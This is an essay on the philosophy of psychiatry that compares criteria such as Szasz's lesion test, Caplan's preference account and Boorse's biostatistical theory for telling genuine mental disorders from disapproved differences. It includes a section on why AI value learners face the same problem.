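# How to tell a genuine disorder from a socially disapproved difference

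## What has to be decided when a difference is called a disorder

In medicine and psychiatry, a disorder is a condition in which something in a person has gone wrong. People have also used the word for differences they disliked. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and "drapetomania" was once a diagnosis for slaves who wanted to escape. Philosophers of psychiatry have proposed several criteria for telling genuine disorders from such cases. In *Mental disorder and social deviance*, Aftab (2020) describes a doubt from the start of his psychiatric training that the legitimacy of the whole profession would be in danger without a valid way to make this distinction.

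### Five claims in one label

The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its diagnostic manual in 2022. The diagnosis covers adults who, at least twelve months after the death of someone close, still grieve so intensely that it disrupts their lives. The association's newspaper, Psychiatric News (2022), reported that Holly Prigerson of Weill Cornell Medicine and two co-authors supported the diagnosis because the condition puts people at risk of intense distress, poor health, early death and suicide, and because proven treatments exist. Someone who applies the label to a widow could mean any or all of the following.

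- Grief as long and intense as hers is rare.
- It is unwelcome, to her or to the people around her.
- It harms her.
- Something inside her, whatever normally lets grief ease, has failed.
- Someone should intervene.

Prigerson's case rests mostly on harm and on the need to intervene. Calling a condition a disorder also implies that something inside the person has failed, which is much harder to check. Some of the five claims can be true when others are false.

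Rarity is the easiest feature to separate from disorder. Great musical talent is rare but nobody treats it, and dentists consider tooth decay a disease even though it is extremely common. A definition based on what is typical of the species therefore needs an exception for common diseases. In a 1976 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Illness* (2001), the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed that a typical condition can still be a disease if its causes are mainly environmental.

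Unwelcomeness is a worse guide, because it matters a great deal who finds the trait unwelcome. Stein, Palk and Kendler (2021), in *What is a mental disorder?*, discuss difficult cases that came up around the manual's fifth edition. They note that racism causes great suffering, but that there is little evidence of mental dysfunction in racists generally. They attribute racism largely to upbringing and culture, and would address it with education and social measures. They treat laziness and jealousy similarly unless these become extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* separates two judgments that are easy to confuse here, that a trait is bad for the person who has it and that it is bad for other people. Some theorists think the contested diagnoses are really based on the second judgment but presented as concern for the person diagnosed.

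Harm to the person is a stronger criterion, but it is not enough either. Ordinary grief or the fear of losing a job can hurt more than many disorders do. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V*, a review of psychiatric classification, contrasts a reading disorder, in which an internal mechanism has failed, with illiteracy, in which none has. Both leave a person unable to read a medicine bottle, but the illiterate person may never have had a teacher.

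Inner failure without harm is harder to illustrate, because people rarely look for failures that do no damage. Hearing voices may be an example. Stein and colleagues point out that many people in the general population hear voices, and that medical treatment is difficult to justify where no harm follows. They also cite community surveys that link such experiences to significant disability, so hearing voices is not always harmless.

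The remaining question is whether to intervene, which is separate from whether something is a disease. A doctor who prescribes contraceptives intervenes without treating a disease, and most doctors sensibly leave a common cold alone, although it is a disease. Even so, official thinking once tied disorder to intervention. *What is in a name?* (Petretto, Mura and colleagues, 2025) quotes a definition that the psychiatric reformers Robert Spitzer and Jean Endicott drafted in the 1970s, under which a disorder implies a "call for action" by the patient, the medical professions and society. That implication is one reason the label is worth disputing.

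### The two manuals

In practice, two books settle most of these questions. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose current version is the DSM-5-TR of 2022. The World Health Organization publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), which covers all of medicine. Its eleventh revision took effect in 2022 with about 17,000 codes for injuries, diseases and causes of death, according to *WHO’s new International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11) comes into effect* (2022), a notice from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

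The first two editions of the DSM, published in 1952 and 1968, described 102 and 182 disorders but had no general definition of a disorder. The third edition introduced one in 1980. The current definition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mental Illness* reproduces, requires a clinically significant disturbance in how a person thinks, feels or behaves that reflects a dysfunction in the processes behind mental life. Disorders usually also involve distress or disability. An expectable reaction to a loss is not a disorder, and political, religious or sexual deviance is not one unless it results from a dysfunction in the individual.

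The official line between disorder and deviance therefore depends on one word, "dysfunction", which the criteria for particular diagnoses do not clarify. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes of anorexia, the criteria list symptoms without specifying what has failed. The same problem arises with grief. The manual does not count expectable grief as a disorder but does count prolonged grief, and the main visible difference between them is how long the grief lasts.

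The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes renaming the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and creating a process for adding genetics, brain imaging and blood markers to diagnosis as the evidence comes in. Better biology would help, but it would not define the word "disorder". Stein and colleagues insist that a biological difference is not in itself a sign of dysfunction.

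Whether a condition appears in a manual is also a separate question from whether it is a disorder, because politics can keep a condition out of a manual as well as put one in. Stein and colleagues recall that the DSM-IV left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder because of worries that the diagnosis would reinforce stereotypes about women at work. The DSM-5 included it.

### Three families of view

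Philosophers disagree mainly about which of the five claims belong in the concept of disorder. Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, describes a patient who is useful for comparing them. Anna is a forty-year-old woman whose heart pumps poorly because one of its valves does not close properly.

Naturalists think that whether Anna has a disease is a question of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Boorse is the main defender of this view, and others include Daniel Hausman and Mahesh Ananth. Boorse's biostatistical theory compares a part of the body with the same part in members of the same species and sex who are of similar age. Anna's heart does less for her survival than the hearts of most women of about forty do for theirs, so by this theory it is diseased. Naturalists can agree that values matter afterwards, when Anna and her doctors decide what to do about it.

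Normativists think value judgments are part of the concept of disorder. Rachel Cooper, one of the best-known, counts a condition as a disease when it is bad to have, the person is unlucky to have it, and medicine could potentially treat it. Anna's condition meets all three criteria. Lennart Nordenfelt and Tristram Engelhardt are also normativists. More radical normativists, called constructivists, hold that people first find a condition harmful and then call whatever bodily process lies behind it abnormal. Normativists need not count every disapproved difference as a disorder, because if "bad" means bad for Anna, her neighbours' dislike of her is irrelevant.

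Hybrid accounts of disorder require both a fact and a value judgment. Their leading proponent, Jerome Wakefield, argued in his harmful dysfunction analysis of 1992 that a disorder is the failure of an internal mechanism to do what natural selection shaped it to do, where the failure also harms the person by the standards of their culture. Hearts exist because they pump, Anna's pumps badly, and her culture regards the resulting weakness as a harm. *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains that both parts are needed because a purely factual test includes harmless deviations and a purely evaluative one risks turning disliked behaviour into illness. Tsou (2021), in *Philosophy of Psychiatry*, defends a looser hybrid that keeps the harm requirement but asks only for an identifiable biological mechanism, which need not be malfunctioning. Some normal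 reactions to stress and loss could therefore count as mental disorders.

Thomas Szasz, the psychiatrist who called mental illness a myth, fits none of these families well. Like naturalists, he thought bodily illness was a matter of anatomical and physiological fact, but he thought "mental illness" was a name for thoughts, feelings and conduct that society disapproves of.

Almost everyone agrees about Anna. The theories give different answers about cases like a woman of thirty with blocked fallopian tubes who has never wanted children. On Boorse's theory she has a disease, whatever her wishes, because her tubes contribute less to reproduction than is typical. On Cooper's it is doubtful whether she has one, because the condition is not obviously bad for her. On Wakefield's a mechanism has plainly failed, but she has a disorder only if her culture counts losing an option she would never use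 as a harm.

The dispute over how to define mental disorder shows no sign of ending. Petretto and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on the subject from the past fifty years and found no agreement. The papers gave roughly fifteen distinct definitions, counting Wakefield's many restatements of his own as one.

### Why a machine that learns values would need the answer

The same problem arises for a value learner, an AI system meant to infer what people want from what they do and say, so that it can help them get it. Suppose a woman tells her friends that she wants to stop smoking and then buys a packet of cigarettes. The system has to separate her reward, meaning what she wants, from her planner, meaning how she gets from her wants to her choices, errors included. Perhaps she wants to smoke, her planner works perfectly and she doesn't mean what she says about stopping. Or perhaps she wants to stop,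 but craving makes her planner fail. Both explanations fit the purchase, and an impossibility theorem shows that observing behaviour can never by itself establish which division is correct.

A system that treats every choice as an expression of what people want will keep supplying the smoker with cigarettes, but one that is too quick to treat choices as mistakes will override people who know what they are doing.

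People often say that a friend was out of his mind to sell the house, that a gambler can't help it, or that a patient's fear is a phobia. Each of these is a mistake label, a human judgment that someone's choice, desire or condition is mistaken, irrational or disordered. Such labels are tempting as training data because they seem to contain exactly the information that behaviour leaves out.

Some disorder labels are disapproval labels, which rest only on the judge's or society's dislike. If a value learner took its labels from American psychiatrists in 1960, it would learn that a man's desire to share his life with another man is a disorder. It would therefore treat the desire as an error in his planning, infer that he really wants something else, perhaps a wife, and try to help him get it. It would also discount anything he said in favour of the desire, because it would already regard the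 desire as a malfunction.

More data would not correct for a dislike that the labellers share. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large enough sample, but a shared dislike pushes all the judgments the same way, so a larger sample just makes the system more confident.

For the system's purposes, "disordered" mainly has to mean that something inside the person has failed, and more narrowly that the failure affects how they form desires or choose. Anna's heart valve is a genuine disorder, but it gives no reason to doubt anything she wants. A man who misreads a timetable and misses his train has made a mistake, though nothing is wrong with him. Even a perfect criterion for disorder could therefore sort only some mistake labels.

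### Three demands on a criterion

A clinician, a judge or a designer of such a system can reasonably ask three things of any proposed criterion.

A criterion for disorder should sort the agreed cases correctly, counting schizophrenia, heart failure and tooth decay as disorders but not talent, pregnancy, illiteracy or ordinary grief. It gives a false positive when it counts a merely disapproved difference as a disorder, and a false negative when it misses a genuine disorder. Both errors do harm. Earlier editions of the DSM excluded many recently bereaved people from a diagnosis of major depression. When the fifth edition dropped that exclusion, critics complained that psychiatry was medicalising normal sorrow, while defenders replied that some mourners really are depressed and need treatment.

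A test for disorder should also be usable by someone who does not already know the answer, and much of the literature is weakest here. Stein and colleagues concede that for many mental conditions nobody knows the causal mechanism, and that clinicians infer a dysfunction from how severe the symptoms are and how much distress they cause. But if distress is the evidence for dysfunction, a test that requires both harm and dysfunction becomes a test for harm alone, and no longer excludes ordinary grief. Stein and colleagues had hoped to draw practical guidelines from their cases, but they ended up with no specific criteria and recommended practical judgment, case by case. That may be good advice for an experienced committee, but it is not much use to a newcomer or a machine, and it gives outsiders no way to check whether a committee's judgment reflects more than its members' tastes.

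Finally, the criterion should make it possible to show that a consensus is wrong. "A disorder is whatever competent psychiatrists treat as one" would be easy to apply and would have matched expert opinion very well in 1960, but it would have been useless to the man in the example. Someone applying the criterion then, with the evidence available then, should have been able to find the profession mistaken. Historians of the question disagree about whether facts could have shown this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two sides in the dispute over homosexuality. One holds that the classification changed because activists lobbied on moral grounds, without any new discovery. Naturalists answer that the activists showed psychiatrists they had been breaking their own factual standards all along. If the naturalists are right, a factual criterion could have exposed the mistake decades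 earlier.

The first and last demands conflict, since in 1960 homosexuality was itself close to an agreed case of disorder. One way to ease the conflict is to test criteria only on cases where people with opposed moral outlooks agree with each other and with the person who has the condition. Tooth decay easily meets this standard, but the test set would leave out some genuine disorders, such as mania, because people in a manic state often feel wonderful and insist that they are well.

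## Looking for a bodily lesion: Szasz's test

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz thought that psychiatric diagnoses, like the diagnosis of a tumour, should rest on finding a bodily lesion, and that hardly any of them did. A pathologist can identify a tumour without asking whether the patient feels ill or whether other people approve of him.

### The argument of 1960

*The Myth of Mental Illness* (Szasz, 1960) starts from the idea that every illness is a departure from some norm. For bodily illness, the norm is the structural and functional integrity of the body, which a doctor can describe in anatomical and physiological terms. Szasz allowed that wanting to be healthy is a value, but he held that what health consists of is a matter of fact.

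He then split what people call mental illness into two groups. The first is disease of the brain, such as syphilis that has attacked the brain or delirium caused by intoxication. Patients with either may think and behave very strangely. Szasz accepted that they were ill, but he wanted doctors to say they had a brain disease, because he thought the word "mental" added nothing.

Szasz called difficulties without a bodily lesion "problems in living". Examples include constant hostility, divorce, and opinions that a person's family finds unbearable. A psychiatrist who calls these illnesses is judging them against a norm, as with bodily illness, but Szasz held that the norm has to be psychosocial, ethical or legal. Taking divorce as a sign of illness assumes that a stable marriage is desirable, and the view that only a mentally ill person would commit murder takes its norm from the law.

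Szasz concluded that psychiatry contradicts itself. Doctors define the problem by ethical and legal standards and then look for a medical remedy, although medicine can correct only medical deviations. He also objected to using "mental illness" as an explanation. People coin the term as shorthand for certain behaviour and then cite it as the cause of that behaviour, much as their ancestors cited witches. He never denied that the troubles were real.

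Szasz had two arguments against the objection that "problems in living" are also brain diseases, with defects nobody has found yet. He claimed that a defect of the nervous system shows up as something like a paralysed limb or a gap in the visual field, and cannot explain a belief, such as a belief in Communism or a belief that one's organs are rotting. He also argued that a doctor who records a belief as a symptom has implicitly compared it with his own beliefs, since a patient's statement that he is Napoleon is a symptom only if the doctor thinks he isn't.

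Neither argument is very good. Szasz's own example, syphilis of the brain, counts against his claim about beliefs, because the disease does disorder people's thinking and convinced some patients that they were enormously rich or powerful. The doctor who judges that a patient is not Napoleon is making a judgment of fact, which he can get right without any opinion about how people ought to live. So Szasz mostly asserts that the norm for a mind must be ethical or social. Boorse and Wakefield both try to supply a factual norm.

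### The restatement and the objection to force

Fifty years later, in a lecture to the Royal College of Psychiatrists that he published in 2011, Szasz put more weight on the definition of disease. He said pathologists define it as a structural or functional alteration of cells, tissues and organs. Because the mind is not a cell, tissue or organ, he argued, it can be ill only metaphorically. He called this an analytic truth, a claim that follows from the meanings of its words and that no discovery could refute.

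Critics used to tell Szasz about patients diagnosed with mental illness who turned out to have a brain tumour. He answered that the diagnosis had been wrong and that the patients had been physically ill all along. He said the same of neurosyphilis and of the madness that beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, can cause. Both moved out of psychiatry once doctors understood them.

This protects the thesis from counterexamples but makes it much less useful. If patients found to have a brain disease were never mentally ill, Szasz could be right that mental illness is a myth even if every patient on a psychiatric ward had a disease. A clinician can use the thesis to reclassify patients once the cause is known, but not to work out which of the people she sees are ill.

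When the cause of a condition was not yet known, Szasz looked for a bodily lesion, meaning an identifiable abnormality in bodily structure. "Demonstrable bodily lesion is the gold standard of medical diagnosis," he wrote, in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *The Economics of Szasz* (2006). On this view, a diagnosis without a lesion is like paper money that no bank will exchange for gold. Szasz accepted that researchers might yet find the lesion of schizophrenia, but he thought that until they did, psychiatrists should be far less certain that it was an illness. He often contrasted schizophrenia with syphilis of the brain, in which patients show neurological signs and die quickly, and the damage is easy to see at autopsy.

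Szasz cared about this distinction largely because psychiatrists can lock people up. A bodily illness does not by itself entitle a doctor to confine anyone, though legal incompetence may justify confinement, and a dangerous contagious disease sometimes may too. Szasz concluded that confining people for a metaphorical illness was a grave violation of their rights, and he compared mental hospitals to prisons. In 1960 he had already asked whom the psychiatrist acts for, since the family, the army or a court may be paying.

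One case in which Szasz testified, recounted in The New Atlantis article *The Myth of Thomas Szasz*, explains some of his anger. In June 1955 Michael Chomentowski paced outside his petrol station in New York State with a rifle and fired two shots into the air, frightening two men who had come to put up a sign for a new shopping centre. The police charged him with possessing a dangerous weapon, but he never stood trial. He told psychiatrists that there was gold under the station and that Jesus had been born there, and they diagnosed a schizophrenic reaction. By 1962 he had spent seven years in institutions, about five years longer than he would have served if convicted. On his brother's advice he had stopped answering the psychiatrists' questions, and they took his silence as evidence of paranoia. They described him as euphoric and talkative in 1955 and as slow and emotionally flat in 1962,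 but gave him the same diagnosis both times.

Chomentowski may well have been deluded in 1955. But psychiatrists who can read both talk and silence as symptoms cannot find out when they are wrong, and a demand for physical evidence would at least have given his family something to contest. The objection to force doesn't depend on the lesion test, though, because patients may refuse treatment even for real illnesses. And as Caplan points out, someone could accept everything Szasz says about mental illness and still favour commitment to protect families.

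### Diseases without lesions and lesions without disease

Robert Kendell, a British psychiatrist, and later Wakefield tested the lesion criterion on bodily medicine, where it ought to work best. They found that it fails even there, because some bodily disorders have no known lesion and some lesions are not disorders.

Some painful diseases have had no known lesion. Doctors treated trigeminal neuralgia, a stabbing pain in the face, as a disease long before they found anything wrong with the tissue. They now trace many cases to a blood vessel pressing on a nerve, but it would be strange to say that patients became ill only when somebody found the vessel. Senile pruritus, a severe itching in old age, is another standard example.

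Many structural abnormalities are harmless. Some people have two toes joined by skin, and a few have their heart on the right side. An anatomist can identify both at a glance, but neither is a disease. A lesion also can't be defined simply as an unusual structure, because tooth decay and atherosclerosis (the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries) are diseases even though they are extremely common.

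A clogged artery is a lesion because it carries less blood, and carrying blood is what arteries are for. A pair of joined toes is not a lesion because the toes still function normally. The deeper objection, which I think Wakefield is right to press, is that nobody can pick out lesions among the variations in human bodies without already knowing what the parts are supposed to do.

If a bodily difference counts as a disease because it involves a malfunction, Szasz needs to explain why memory, perception or fear cannot malfunction too.

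Szasz's defenders reply that he took his definition of disease from pathology rather than inventing it, and that pathology textbooks have no entry for schizophrenia or depression. That is true, but pathologists study tissue, so their textbooks would omit disorders without visible tissue damage whether or not such disorders exist.

A better reply is that Szasz's definition included function from the start. He wrote of "structural and functional integrity" in 1960 and of functional alteration in 2011, so high blood pressure, which Kendell thought the test excluded, can count as a disease. But this reply gives up what made the test attractive. The brain is an organ, and if a change in how an organ works is enough, then schizophrenia could be a disease even in a brain that looks healthy under a microscope.

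A follower of Szasz could still say that we can state the function of a heart in physiological terms, but we can't say what a desire is for without saying how people should live. This objection has some force for sexual desire or grief, but much less for perception. A woman who hears a voice in an empty room misperceives the room, whatever anyone thinks of her way of life.

### How far biomarkers could do the job

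A biomarker is a measurable sign in the body, such as a protein in the blood or a pattern on a brain scan. If psychiatrists had reliable biomarkers, they could meet Szasz's demand case by case. In *Statement by David Kupfer, MD* (May 2013), Kupfer, who chaired the group revising the DSM, wrote that the profession had anticipated such markers since the 1970s and was "still waiting."

In *The Future of DSM*, one of the five papers in the American Psychiatric Association's 2026 roadmap, Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues (2026) conclude that no biomarker is sensitive and specific enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease. A sensitive test picks up most of the people who have a condition, and a specific one rarely flags people who don't.

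Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026) reviews the most promising candidates. One research consortium used brain recordings, scans, eye tracking and cognitive tests to sort people with psychosis into three biological types, which cut across the existing diagnoses. About 27% of people with depression have raised levels of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, and do better on certain other antidepressants than on the usual first-choice drugs, such as Prozac. Another 25% or so show reduced activity in the brain regions that control attention and planning, and may benefit more from cognitive behavioural therapy or magnetic brain stimulation.

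Genetic scores show how far all this is from a test for disorder. People whose score for schizophrenia is in the top tenth have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis. If one person in a hundred would otherwise develop schizophrenia, a little over two in a hundred people with a high score would develop it, and about 98 never would. A member of the team working on the manual also writes, in Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry*, that genetic markers are not ready for the clinic.

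Most of these markers could help a doctor choose a treatment for someone who already has a diagnosis. But Stein and colleagues warn that a biological difference is not in itself a sign of dysfunction, and this applies even to an excellent marker. Researchers find markers by comparing people who have a diagnosis with people who don't, and they could have done the same with homosexuality in 1960. Caplan asks whether anyone would call being a nun a mental illness if nuns turned out to have a distinctive brain chemistry.

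The exception doesn't help psychiatry against Szasz either. He would have said that Alzheimer's disease is a disease of the brain and belongs to neurology.

### Caplan's version: could the person do otherwise?

The economist Caplan offers a version of Szasz's distinction that doesn't require laboratory tests. Economists describe a person's choices in terms of constraints and preferences. Constraints are the limits that her money, time and abilities put on what she can do. Preferences are how she ranks the options that remain.

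Physical illness mostly tightens a person's constraints. If a healthy woman walks four miles in an hour and flu cuts that to two, she covers half the distance however she divides her day between walking and resting. Most mental illness, Caplan argues, leaves a person's options unchanged and consists of an unusual ranking of them. An alcoholic puts drink above career and family, and someone with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) strongly dislikes work and loves variety. These preferences are extreme but can be consistent. On Econlib (2018), he wrote more bluntly that the mentally ill have "socially disapproved preferences".

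For unclear cases, Caplan proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test", which classes a behaviour as a preference if a change in incentives alone would change it, and as a constraint if not. Suppose a man drinks ten beers every evening and says he can't stop, but stops when a clinic offers him fifty dollars for each evening that a breath test shows he is sober. The money didn't give him the ability to stop, so he must have been able to stay sober all along, and by Caplan's test his drinking was a preference. No payment or threat would make a paralysed man walk, so his paralysis is a constraint.

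The example is close to real practice. Caplan cites research in which many heavy users of alcohol and drugs gave them up for moderate payments. He also cites psychiatric wards where threats, screaming and delusional talk declined when patients could earn tokens for snacks and passes. Caplan admits that the test is less decisive when behaviour doesn't change, because the person might prefer death. He accepts that genuine hallucinations are the psychiatric symptoms most likely to be constraints, since nobody can stop seeing something on command, but he doubts many of the people who report them.

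The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015) with two imaginary patients. Alice has depression and ADHD, and Bob, a driven executive, has flu. Both call in sick, can't concentrate and lie in bed all day, and both wish they could work. Alexander saw no reason to call Alice's trouble a preference and Bob's a constraint. Caplan answered in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* (January 2020) that flu reduces ability as well as desire, giving the example that he can't lift as much weight when he is ill.

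Alexander's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020) argues that the reason people mind flu is not that they can lift less weight. It then turns to illnesses that don't limit physical ability even in that way. A person with a migraine lies in a dark room and groans, but at gunpoint she would get up and go to a loud party, so by Caplan's test her migraine is a preference for dark rooms. Caplan could reply that the pain is the illness, and that it wouldn't stop at gunpoint. But neither would a depressed person's misery or an anxious person's fear. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* (2023), Alexander complained that Caplan had never dealt with this objection. It is the most damaging of his objections, because any answer that counts migraine as an illness seems to count depression as one too.

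Alexander also doubts that there is a clear line between being unwilling and being unable. A tired runner stops at five kilometres. Threatened with death, he manages six, then seven, and with his family's lives and a million dollars at stake he struggles on to 7.1, where he collapses. It seems arbitrary to say that he merely preferred not to run the seventh kilometre but was unable to run beyond 7.1, when the same exhaustion stopped him each time. Caplan grants that there are grey areas but thinks they are small, and insists that a person who does something either wanted to or had to. Alexander replies that the size of the grey areas hardly matters, because the cases people argue about are the ones that fall in them.

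He prefers to think of competing pulls. In his example, a drinker's wish to look after his family has a strength of 100 and his urge to drink has a strength of 200, so he drinks. Naltrexone, a drug against craving, lowers the urge to 180, and Alcoholics Anonymous raises the wish to 120. Therapy adds 10 to the wish, and his boss's threat to sack him adds 20. Staking money on staying sober and reading a book on self-control add 20 each, and he stays sober by 190 to 180. Then a friend dies, the urge rises by 20, he stops going to meetings, and he drinks again. A gun would have kept him sober at every stage, so we learn little from his response to a gun about how hard it is for him to do what he wants without one.

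On this view, a mental illness gives people strong urges that they themselves reject. Alexander estimates that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients come voluntarily. Caplan asks why they couldn't simply be tired of their own preferences. He also bets that most gay teenagers would even now take a pill to end their same-sex attraction, and asks whether that makes them sick. Alexander concedes that a gay man in a strict religious community has urges he rejects, as does a person of normal weight who longs to be thinner. He offers no clear rule for excluding these cases. This is a serious weakness, because people often reject their own desires after years of hearing others condemn those desires.

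Delusions are the hardest case for Caplan, but he argues that people often choose these too. For example, believing that the FBI is watching him lets an unimportant man feel important. John Nash, the mathematician who had schizophrenia, toned down his behaviour to avoid hospital. Caplan argues that if Nash truly couldn't help seeing himself as godlike, he would have expected to be able to free himself at will. Alexander replies that he would say anything about where Greenland is to escape electric shocks, but would still believe that it is in the north. Caplan's inference also assumes that deluded people act on everything their beliefs imply, which few people do. The token programmes have a similar limitation, since they measured what patients said and did, not what they believed.

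Caplan has a better point about which beliefs psychiatrists count as delusions. The DSM excludes beliefs that are ordinary in a person's culture, so an absurd belief that would count as a religion if a million people held it may be a symptom if only one does. But some symptoms of schizophrenia look like constraints even by Caplan's own test. Alexander told patients whose speech wandered or ran on rhymes that he was more likely to discharge them if they could produce a coherent sentence, and as far as he could tell, they couldn't. These were one doctor's informal trials, but they are the kind of experiment his test calls for.

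### The errors that result

Szasz's test and Caplan's are both very good at rejecting diagnoses based only on disapproval, and neither has to wait for public opinion to change. In 1960, a psychiatrist who called a man's love for another man a disorder could not have shown him a lesion. By Caplan's test the man was not ill either, since he could hide the relationship to keep his job.

The same strictness produces false negatives. Without a lesion, schizophrenia, mania and severe depression remain at best unproven illnesses. The result also depends on what science has discovered, as well as on the patient's condition. Before anyone had connected the grand delusions of syphilis of the brain with damaged tissue, a man dying of the disease would have counted as having only a problem in living.

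A value learner that sorted its labels by Szasz's test would throw out the labels that reflect disapproval, but also many sound ones. If a man refused to eat because he believed his food was poisoned, the learner would discard his doctors' judgment that he is ill and might well infer that he prefers to go hungry.

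## Comparing with normal function: Boorse's biostatistical theory

Boorse agreed with Szasz that any sound idea of mental health has to follow the model of bodily medicine, but he thought that model should define disease by impaired function rather than unusual structure. If every unusual structure were a disease, a champion runner's heart might count as diseased along with a failing one. Boorse proposed to judge a heart by how well it does what hearts normally do. He thought biology and statistics could determine what hearts normally do, and how well a heart must do it to be healthy, without relying on anyone's values.

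### The clauses

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, set out the theory in four clauses.

1. The reference class is the group with which doctors should compare a person. It is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", which for Boorse means an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a part or process is a contribution that it typically makes, in members of that class, to their individual survival and reproduction.
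3. A member of the class is healthy if every internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Thorell (2021) points out in *Pathology as Reduced Efficiency* that Boorse kept these definitions in 2014 but replaced "disease" with "pathological condition". The new term is less misleading because he had always meant "disease" to include broken bones and gunshot wounds.

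The second clause needs the most explanation. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps its owner survive, so pumping is its function. The contribution must also be typical. If a squirrel once escaped a car because its tail had caught in a crack, defence against cars would still not be a function of squirrels' tails. Boorse conceded that the choice of goals depends partly on biologists' interests, since an ecologist might care more about the survival of the species. He chose individual survival and reproduction because he found those goals in physiology textbooks. Given a set of goals, whether a part contributes to them is a question about causes. Boorse defines functions by what parts typically do for people now, whereas Wakefield defines them by why the parts evolved.

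The word "ready" in the third clause also means that a person can have a disease without ever needing the impaired function. A man with haemophilia whose family protects him from every cut still has a disease, because his blood would not clot if he were cut.

These clauses fit many medical judgments that are otherwise puzzling. Being unable to regrow a lost arm and having blood that doesn't clot are both misfortunes, but only the clotting problem is a disease, because clotting is typical of humans and regrowing limbs is not. For the same reason, a person who makes no insulin has a disease and a person who makes no vitamin C does not. Ordinary shortness may spoil someone's life more than a mild allergy would, but doctors don't count it as a disease.

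In *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, Boorse (1975) compared health to the mechanical condition of a 1965 Volkswagen. The car is in perfect condition if it matches the designer's specification, even if the design is poor. A high-performance carburettor might make it a better car without improving its condition as a Volkswagen. Human beings have no designer, so physiologists have to discover the specification by studying what is typical of the species.

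### Disease without illness

The 1975 paper also explains why, if disease is a matter of fact, doctors seem to make value judgments all the time. Boorse argued that they use two concepts. Disease is the theoretical one, and it applies to plants and fruit flies as much as to people. Illness is a narrower, practical concept. A disease is an illness only if it is serious enough to incapacitate, and therefore is undesirable for the person who has it, entitles them to special treatment, and validly excuses behaviour that people would normally criticise.

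Those three conditions involve values, so a disease may not count as an illness. People don't usually call in sick with a single dental cavity, and a man with flat feet may be glad to have them if they exempt him from the draft. Boorse compared the difference between disease and illness to the difference between untruth and dishonesty. A householder who misleads the Gestapo about the Jews in his attic tells an untruth, but we would not call him dishonest.

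Under Boorse's theory, almost everyone has some disease. The normativist Lennart Nordenfelt objected that a single malfunctioning cell would be enough. Boorse accepted this in 1997, since pathologists do record dead cells as pathology, and denied only that it makes everyone ill. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, gives the example of emphysema, a lung disease that pathologists define by damage to the air spaces. They find it in up to half the population. The rate in a health survey is only 18 people per thousand, because the survey counts only people who have been told by a doctor or other health worker that they have it.

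Boorse accepts narrower concepts built on the basic concept of disease. In a 1997 passage reprinted in his 2024 paper, he lists harmful disease, treatable disease, disease that insurance should cover, and disease that should remove criminal responsibility. He calls these "disease-plus" concepts. Values may determine the "plus", but every such concept still requires a disease in the factual sense. *A clarification on the Boorse–Wakefield debate about health* (2022) raises the possibility that Boorse's concept is theoretical and Wakefield's therapeutic, in which case their dispute over harm may be partly about words.

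### One score and two reference classes

Suppose researchers can score how well some part of the body or mind does its job. In a man's reference class, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 15. Doctors agree to count the lowest 2.5% of scores as pathological. That cutoff lies 1.96 standard deviations below the average, at 100 − 1.96 × 15, or about 70.6. The man scores 65, so he has a pathological condition.

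The 2.5% figure is a choice. Boorse wrote that the distance from the average at which disease begins can only be "conventionally chosen". If doctors counted only the lowest 0.5%, the line would fall to about 61.4 and the man would be healthy. Boorse thought this usually made no practical difference, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. He may be right about a failing liver, but sadness and distractibility vary by degrees, so the position of the line determines whether a great many people count as disordered.

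The choice of reference class can matter even more. Suppose the man also belongs to a subgroup that averages 85, with the same spread. Compared with that subgroup, he is pathological only if he scores below 85 − 29.4, or about 55.6. His score of 65 now counts as healthy, with about 9% of the subgroup scoring lower, although nothing inside him has changed. Roughly one in six members of the subgroup fall below the original line of 70.6 and are therefore pathological by the larger group's standard, compared with one in forty by the subgroup's own.

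If the subgroup is men over seventy, many people would find the second comparison fairer. But if it is heavy drinkers and the score measures liver function, the comparison is absurd because it counts damaged livers as healthy.

### Which classes count

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, uses the example of heavy drinkers to argue that Boorse's theory is not value-free. The theory depends on reference classes, because a level of testosterone that is normal in a man is a sign of disease in a woman. But it can't allow every class, or liver damage would count as normal among heavy drinkers. Boorse therefore has to say which classes are appropriate. He can't justify the choice by saying that age is a normal variation while alcoholic liver damage is a disease, because that assumes the distinction the theory is supposed to explain. He needs a fact that justifies using age and sex as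 reference classes but not drinking.

Kingma argues that Boorse's definition of a reference class as natural, uniform and the product of a design gives no reason to include age and sex groups but exclude groups defined by a disease. If "natural" means occurring in nature, diseases qualify. If it means common, short-sighted people qualify and queen bees do not, although queen bees surely need their own class. People with a genetic syndrome can be as uniform as any age group, which is partly why doctors recognise the syndrome so easily. Design does not exclude Huntington's disease either, since it is determined by genes, as sex is.

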